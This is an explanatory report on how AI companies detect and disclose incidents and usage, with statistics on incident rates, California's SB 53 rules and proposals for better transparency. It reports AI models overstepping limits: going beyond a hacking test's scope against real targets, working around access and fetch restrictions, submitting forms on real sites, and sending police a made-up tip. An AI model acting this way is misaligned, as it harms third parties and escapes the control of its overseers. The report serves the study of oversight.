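The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported another case in August. It had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The safeguards were again off, and AISI had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

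| What the investigators examined | Runs or transcripts with an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's runs with Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's original search | 3 of about 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's wider search | 4 of about 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

The last two rows cover nearly the same incidents, and both count each incident as one transcript. The incidents look about 2,500 times rarer in the wider search because Anthropic added hundreds of millions of transcripts from other kinds of work. Including unrelated traffic can make harmful use look like a tiny share of the total in the same way. A random sample of a million of the 481 million transcripts would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of the four incidents.

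AISI's test gave a capable model a hacking task with its safeguards off. The resulting rate shows what the model may do under those conditions, which token counts can't show, but it isn't an estimate of how Claude behaves for ordinary customers.

The wider search is only partly reassuring. It found all four known incidents, but a method that catches only 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four. Anthropic also designed the search after it knew about these incidents, so finding them again was an easier test than finding new ones.

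Smaller incidents are probably more common. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the actions it describes into four groups:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages

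Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, Claude sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic considers these actions much less severe than the four break-ins and says they had minimal real-world impact. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic cut off web access in all its internal tests (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*).

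These disclosures are better evidence about oversight than token growth, because they describe what a model did, what it had access to, and how long people took to notice. They give reason to worry, since in several cases nobody noticed for weeks or months, but they don't show that people had lost the ability to stop the models.

In threat reports and incident disclosures, companies can report only what they find. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, about one a month. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes what is presumably one of them, an operation that promoted a self-described expert community based in Israel. If the number exposed doubled next year, that could mean more operations or better detection. The operators' own messages are also an unreliable measure of impact. For example, OpenAI found that the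 Russian group took credit for events it had nothing to do with.

### Use inside AI companies, and what the law makes them report

Public usage data leave out privately run models and almost all of AI companies' internal use. The missing internal use may matter more for loss of control, because these companies give their newest models access to company code and computers.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses customers' use of the company's models separately from the company's own use. One danger it examines is *misalignment*, when a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The report concludes that the kinds of misalignment Anthropic already knows about, or that appear only in certain situations, are less likely to lead to a catastrophe through customers' use than through the company's own. If that is right, published usage data mostly describe the setting where these kinds of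 misalignment are less dangerous.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, closes part of this gap. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

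The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers:

- tampering with or theft of a model's parameters that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

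The false police tip would almost certainly not qualify. The four break-ins probably wouldn't either, since nobody has reported injuries from them. Most of what the public learned about unintended actions by AI models in 2026 therefore came from companies that chose to disclose it. The law also doesn't require companies to report figures on ordinary use, so the state could receive a report of one incident without knowing whether it occurred among a thousand jobs or a billion.

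### Proposals for better disclosure

Some researchers want usage reporting to become regular and uniform. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024), propose reports modelled on those social media companies publish. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024), suggest that governments collect information on where companies build models into products, how people use those products, and what incidents follow. Linking these three kinds of information would address the main weakness of current usage data, which don't show what happens after the model responds.

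Companies could make usage data much more useful by also publishing how many jobs their agents carry out and what share of those agents can take irreversible actions. They could give the classifier's error rates beside every figure for a rare category, and report how many transcripts they searched for incidents, because a company that searches more will find more. Anthropic reported four break-ins after scanning 481 million transcripts, but a company that scanned none would look safer because it could truthfully report that it knew of none.

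If companies shared the identities of the groups behind misuse, that could also help estimate how much misuse goes unnoticed. Suppose one company found 30 influence operations, another found 20, and six were on both lists. The second company would have found 20% of the operations that the first one knew about. If it found the same share of all operations, there would be 100 in total, and the two companies would have missed 56. In practice, companies tip each other off, which makes the lists overlap more and the estimate too low.

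Other proposals would give outsiders access to the underlying records. Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers was a limited step in that direction, and EU law already requires the largest online platforms to give data to approved researchers who study systemic risks. Anthropic's work with METR supports going further, since the company found the transcripts of the fourth break-in only because it was preparing to share its records.

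The privacy objection is strongest for the conversations that matter most here. Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts hasn't agreed to let a researcher read the conversation, and people might stop asking for help if they thought a stranger would read it. Differential privacy would protect them, but investigators studying an influence campaign need to read the messages and connect the accounts, which they can't do with anonymous totals. Confidential access for a few approved evaluators or a regulator would suit that work better than a public dataset.

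Companies also have commercial reasons to object. Competitors could use detailed usage figures to see which products are growing, and a single large customer might be recognisable in them. Publishing the figures a few months late or as ranges would reduce both problems. OpenRouter publishes daily token counts for the leading models and has kept growing, though its rankings advertise its service more than sales figures would advertise a developer's.

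Security is a better reason to withhold some details. A full account of how a company detects misuse would help people avoid detection, and Anthropic did not name the organisations in its October report, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These risks justify keeping methods and names confidential, but they are a weak reason to withhold the number of incidents a company found or transcripts it searched.
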